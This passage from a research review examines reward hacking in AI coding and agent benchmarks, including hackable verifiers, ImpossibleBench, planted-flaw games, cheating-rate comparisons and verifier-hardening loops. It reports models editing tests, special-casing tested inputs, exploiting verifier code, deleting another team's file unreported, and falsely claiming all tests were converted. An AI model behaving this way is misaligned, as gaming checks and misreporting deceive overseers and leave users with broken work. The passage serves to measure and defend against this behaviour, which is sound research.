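| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closest to ordinary training, where a model doesn't see the reference patch. The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference elsewhere may be a legitimate alternative. The sample is small and comes from only two of the 12 projects. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, finding 11 hackable ones would be compatible with a true rate from 13% to 36%.

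Comparing each patch with the reference turned out to be essential. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct repair. For a small bug, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to fix it, even for a model that has orders to cheat. (The model may also have remembered the repair from its training data.)

These attackers had instructions to cheat, so their success doesn't show how often wrong patches earn reward in practice. Rajan therefore also examined 5,016 traces that other researchers had used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan's program compared 873 non-identical patches with the reference, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong repairs,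 though the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the verdicts of two reviewing models were combined. No person labelled the patches. The rate was 2.3% in a newer set of traces from the chip company NVIDIA.

It is less clear how much harm such data does. Rajan makes no claim about this but cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.20 points.

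### Terminal tasks and newer benchmarks

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks in which an agent works through a command line, for example to install software or configure a server. They told three language models to pass without doing the task, but did not let them read the verifier's code. The models passed in 4,848 traces, and a language model acting as judge classified 75% of these as cheating. By this measure, 323 tasks (16%) were hackable. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

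Many tasks had several weaknesses. One task asked for a working virtual display in three resolutions, and agents passed it with fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake program that printed the expected text. Blocking only one of these methods would have left the other two.

Publications that report the same 3,632 cheating traces give different counts of hackable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the first release of the data, drew on 1,860 tasks and listed 331 hackable environments, while a later paper by some of the same researchers gives 409. The five benchmarks overlap, so the difference may come from how duplicate tasks were handled. The share of tasks that are hackable is between 16% and 22%.

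Newer benchmarks are not always better. Before releasing SWE-bench Pro V2, its developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks, yet Rajan's attacker still found a wrong patch that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacker succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks, both times after reading the verifier.

Models don't necessarily cheat often on hackable tasks. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 8% of tasks were hackable, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing submissions from leading models. That count is a lower bound because the reviewers left 15 other cases undecided.

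Rajan also tried to confirm the first audit using public results. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But Sonnet 5.5 could hack nearly all the tasks it could pass at all, so most of the gap probably reflects tasks that are easier to pass for any reason, and a high pass rate alone is poor evidence of a weak verifier.

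### Correct work that fails

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, the company that develops GPT, audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
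- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". This name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited. These were difficult for o3 and probably have faulty tests more often than the others. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500.

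OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. A review by software agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, counting both kinds of error, and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

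Passing a task with an unreasonable test can be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history, so the verifier, though strict, partly measured memory.

### What the reward record leaves out

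If a verifier rejects correct work, the model loses reward it deserved. If it accepts wrong work, the model learns to do more of it. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then

p · (1 − q)

but training pushes up only p. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up and the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

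Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record of prompts, responses and verdicts is not enough to determine whether the verifier accepted any wrong responses. An accepted response gets the same verdict whether it is correct or wrong, so more data from the same verifier doesn't help. They also prove that no correction based on this record is guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

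The proof leaves out any other knowledge of the task. A programmer reading the responses, or a program comparing them with a reference patch, would identify many of the wrong ones. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit and show that auditing some accepted responses can make wrong answers rarer and correct ones more common, provided the resulting correction outweighs the reward for wrong answers.

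### Repairing a verifier without breaking it

Adding tests can catch wrong work that the existing tests accept, but the new tests can also reject correct work, so they need checking. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the reference patch.

Another language model judged whether each new test would block the exploit it was meant for. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In one experiment, the judge labeled seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was. Checking that each new test passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one catches these errors. With this check, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong repairs in the 5,016 training traces.

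Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses as well. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A hacker model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
2. A fixer model changes the verifier to reject the successful exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes.

The hacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, but the hacker could read the verifier's code. The repaired verifiers were then tested against stronger models that could not read it. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, it fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker received descriptions of known exploits, the Terminal Bench rate fell only from 50%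 to 39%.

KernelBench was easier to repair because all its tasks share one verifier, so a single repair protects them all. But the fixer also blocked a legitimate coding approach. The researchers had relied on only the reference solution for the honest attempt, not a solver model, and the reference solution didn't take that approach.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved the verifier to a separate sandbox and copied only the agent's finished work into it. They then ran a similar loop with the weaker model GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

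| Attacker | Verifier hidden: original | After separation | After repairs | Verifier visible: original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Pass rates for honest attempts changed by only around two percentage points. A weaker model can therefore make a verifier much harder for a stronger one to cheat, as long as the stronger one can't read it. When Opus 5 could read the repaired verifier, nearly two-thirds of its attacks still succeeded. This matters for public benchmarks because their tests may be in a model's training data. The weaker model could solve all 102 tasks, so the results may not carry over to tasks it can't solve.

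### Impossible tasks

An audit with an attacker measures what a task permits. A tester can measure how readily a model cheats without encouragement by giving it a task that it can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and changes the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers for the same input.

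Under the instructions, the description takes priority and the model must not change the tests. Any pass is therefore a violation, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the original repair and an empty patch failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and handled it as a special case, or that returned different outputs for the same input on different calls. The last two methods comply with the explicit rule against editing tests but violate the unstated requirement to solve the general problem.

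Such contradictions are unusual, and a programmer who found one at work would probably ask which side was right. In the main experiments, the models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received feedback on the tests they had failed. High cheating rates in that situation don't mean a model cheats equally often on tasks it can solve.

### Planted flaws

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task solvable and adds a shortcut. Agents play text games, such as Wordle, with access to a small file system. Depending on the game, the files may contain the solution, code with a bug, or an opponent's private instructions. The environment automatically records when an agent uses one of these, so no judge has to read the trace.

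In 21 games with 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, and individual models averaged between 8.5% and 28.5%. The rate varied widely by type of flaw. Agents exploited bugs in 34.8% of trials on average but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited bugs in 28% of trials, so a low hack rate on one flaw is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

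Agents that cheated once in a series of games nearly always cheated again. Most models also cheated more when the games were harder. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the episode. A shorter limit can make a forbidden shortcut more worthwhile, as in the queue of cars.

The automatic record is reliable only for the flaws the designers planted, and agents may find others. An agent that opens a file out of curiosity is also recorded as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the method to realistic command-line tasks. It varies how much the prompt reveals about the flaw to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't mention.

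### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

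| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover more than faked test results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Faisal reports that each scenario variant ran five times. The lowest rates therefore probably rest on a handful of runs, and the order of the two best models means little, but the gap between 1% and 60% is far too large to be chance.

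Other tests give different rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating only if it goes beyond the stated scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. In its cybersecurity tests, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). A language model looked for the violations and may have missed some. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table, and the tasks differ, so the two sets of figures don't show whether cheating has declined.

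### Answers that run out of room

The maximum length of a response corresponds to an episode's time limit. A response ends in termination if the model produces a marker that means "finished", or in truncation if it reaches the maximum length. If the limit cuts off a mathematical argument one line before the result, the verifier finds no answer and gives no reward, even if every step was sound.

The remedy for the simulated robots was to include the estimated value of the last state, but most training methods for language models have no such estimate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods learn from the complete return and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. A common method, GRPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and earn 1 point each,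 while two wrong responses and two cut-off responses earn 0. The average is 0.5, so training treats the cut-off responses like the wrong ones and makes all the steps in them less likely, including the sound ones.

DAPO, a training method from 2025, has two remedies. The first leaves cut-off responses out of the update. The model then no longer learns that sound but long reasoning is bad, but it doesn't learn to be brief either. The second is a penalty that increases gradually towards the limit of 20,480 tokens:

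0, for up to 16,384 tokens
(16,384 − length) / 4,096, from there to the limit
−1, beyond the limit

A correct answer earns 1 point before the penalty, so it earns 0.5 points at 18,432 tokens and almost none just below the limit. The penalty teaches the model to finish early but doesn't reward it for shortening an answer that is already below 16,384 tokens.

DAPO adds its changes to GRPO one at a time and measures accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition. Leaving out cut-off responses raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, the gradual penalty raised it to 41%, and the complete method reached 50%. The treatment of cut-off responses therefore accounted for nearly half of the improvement, though the gains may depend on the order of the changes, and current models are far better at mathematics.

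LCPO, also from 2025, puts the desired length in the prompt, so the model can take it into account. It subtracts 0.0003 points for every token by which the response is too long or too short. The model learns to hit the requested length, which can mean padding a short answer. A correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A variant treats the requested length as a maximum instead.

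LEASH treats length as a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training, much as Roy and colleagues did for their video-game characters. The designer sets a target length, and the model learns to use fewer tokens overall. As with other limits on an average, short answers to easy questions can offset a few very long answers.

None of these methods determines whether a cut-off answer would have been correct. A designer could find out by letting a sample of cut-off answers continue past the limit, as with the hopping robot. Measuring the prompts before choosing a limit is also worthwhile. Sagtani and Garg found that a planned limit of 1,024 tokens would have removed every correct answer from their training examples, because the examples needed up to 1,664 tokens.

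### Stating a rule or enforcing it

The designer can put an unstated constraint into the prompt or build it into the environment. Adding it to the prompt takes almost no effort and can work very well. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test. All versions of the prompt prohibited changing the tests, so the improvement came from telling the model what to do instead.

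Letting models end a task by asking for human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini added this option to the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

A stated rule also makes it possible to tell disobedience from misunderstanding. If nobody has told an agent that the internet is off limits, looking up the answer may be reasonable.

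But prompts don't work equally well everywhere. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. Four models cheated more under this prompt, although some of these increases could be chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

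If the prompt forbids a shortcut but the verifier rewards it, the model earns points during training for ignoring the prompt. The more often this happens, the more training reinforces breaking the written rule.

An environment can enforce a constraint without relying on the model to follow it. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance and prevented them from cheating by editing tests, but it did not prevent them from writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

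File permissions can protect the tests but can't ensure that a solution is general. To check that, the verifier needs inputs that the model hasn't seen, and the task description has to make clear what a general solution should cover. If it doesn't, the hidden inputs become another test that rejects correct work.

Enforcement also has the weakness Quint and colleagues found in Space Invaders, where agents returned to forbidden moves once the block was gone. A model that never had the chance to edit the tests hasn't necessarily learned to leave them alone, and most users' own projects have no hidden tests or separate verifier. Zhang (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to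 work, then reported that it had converted them all.
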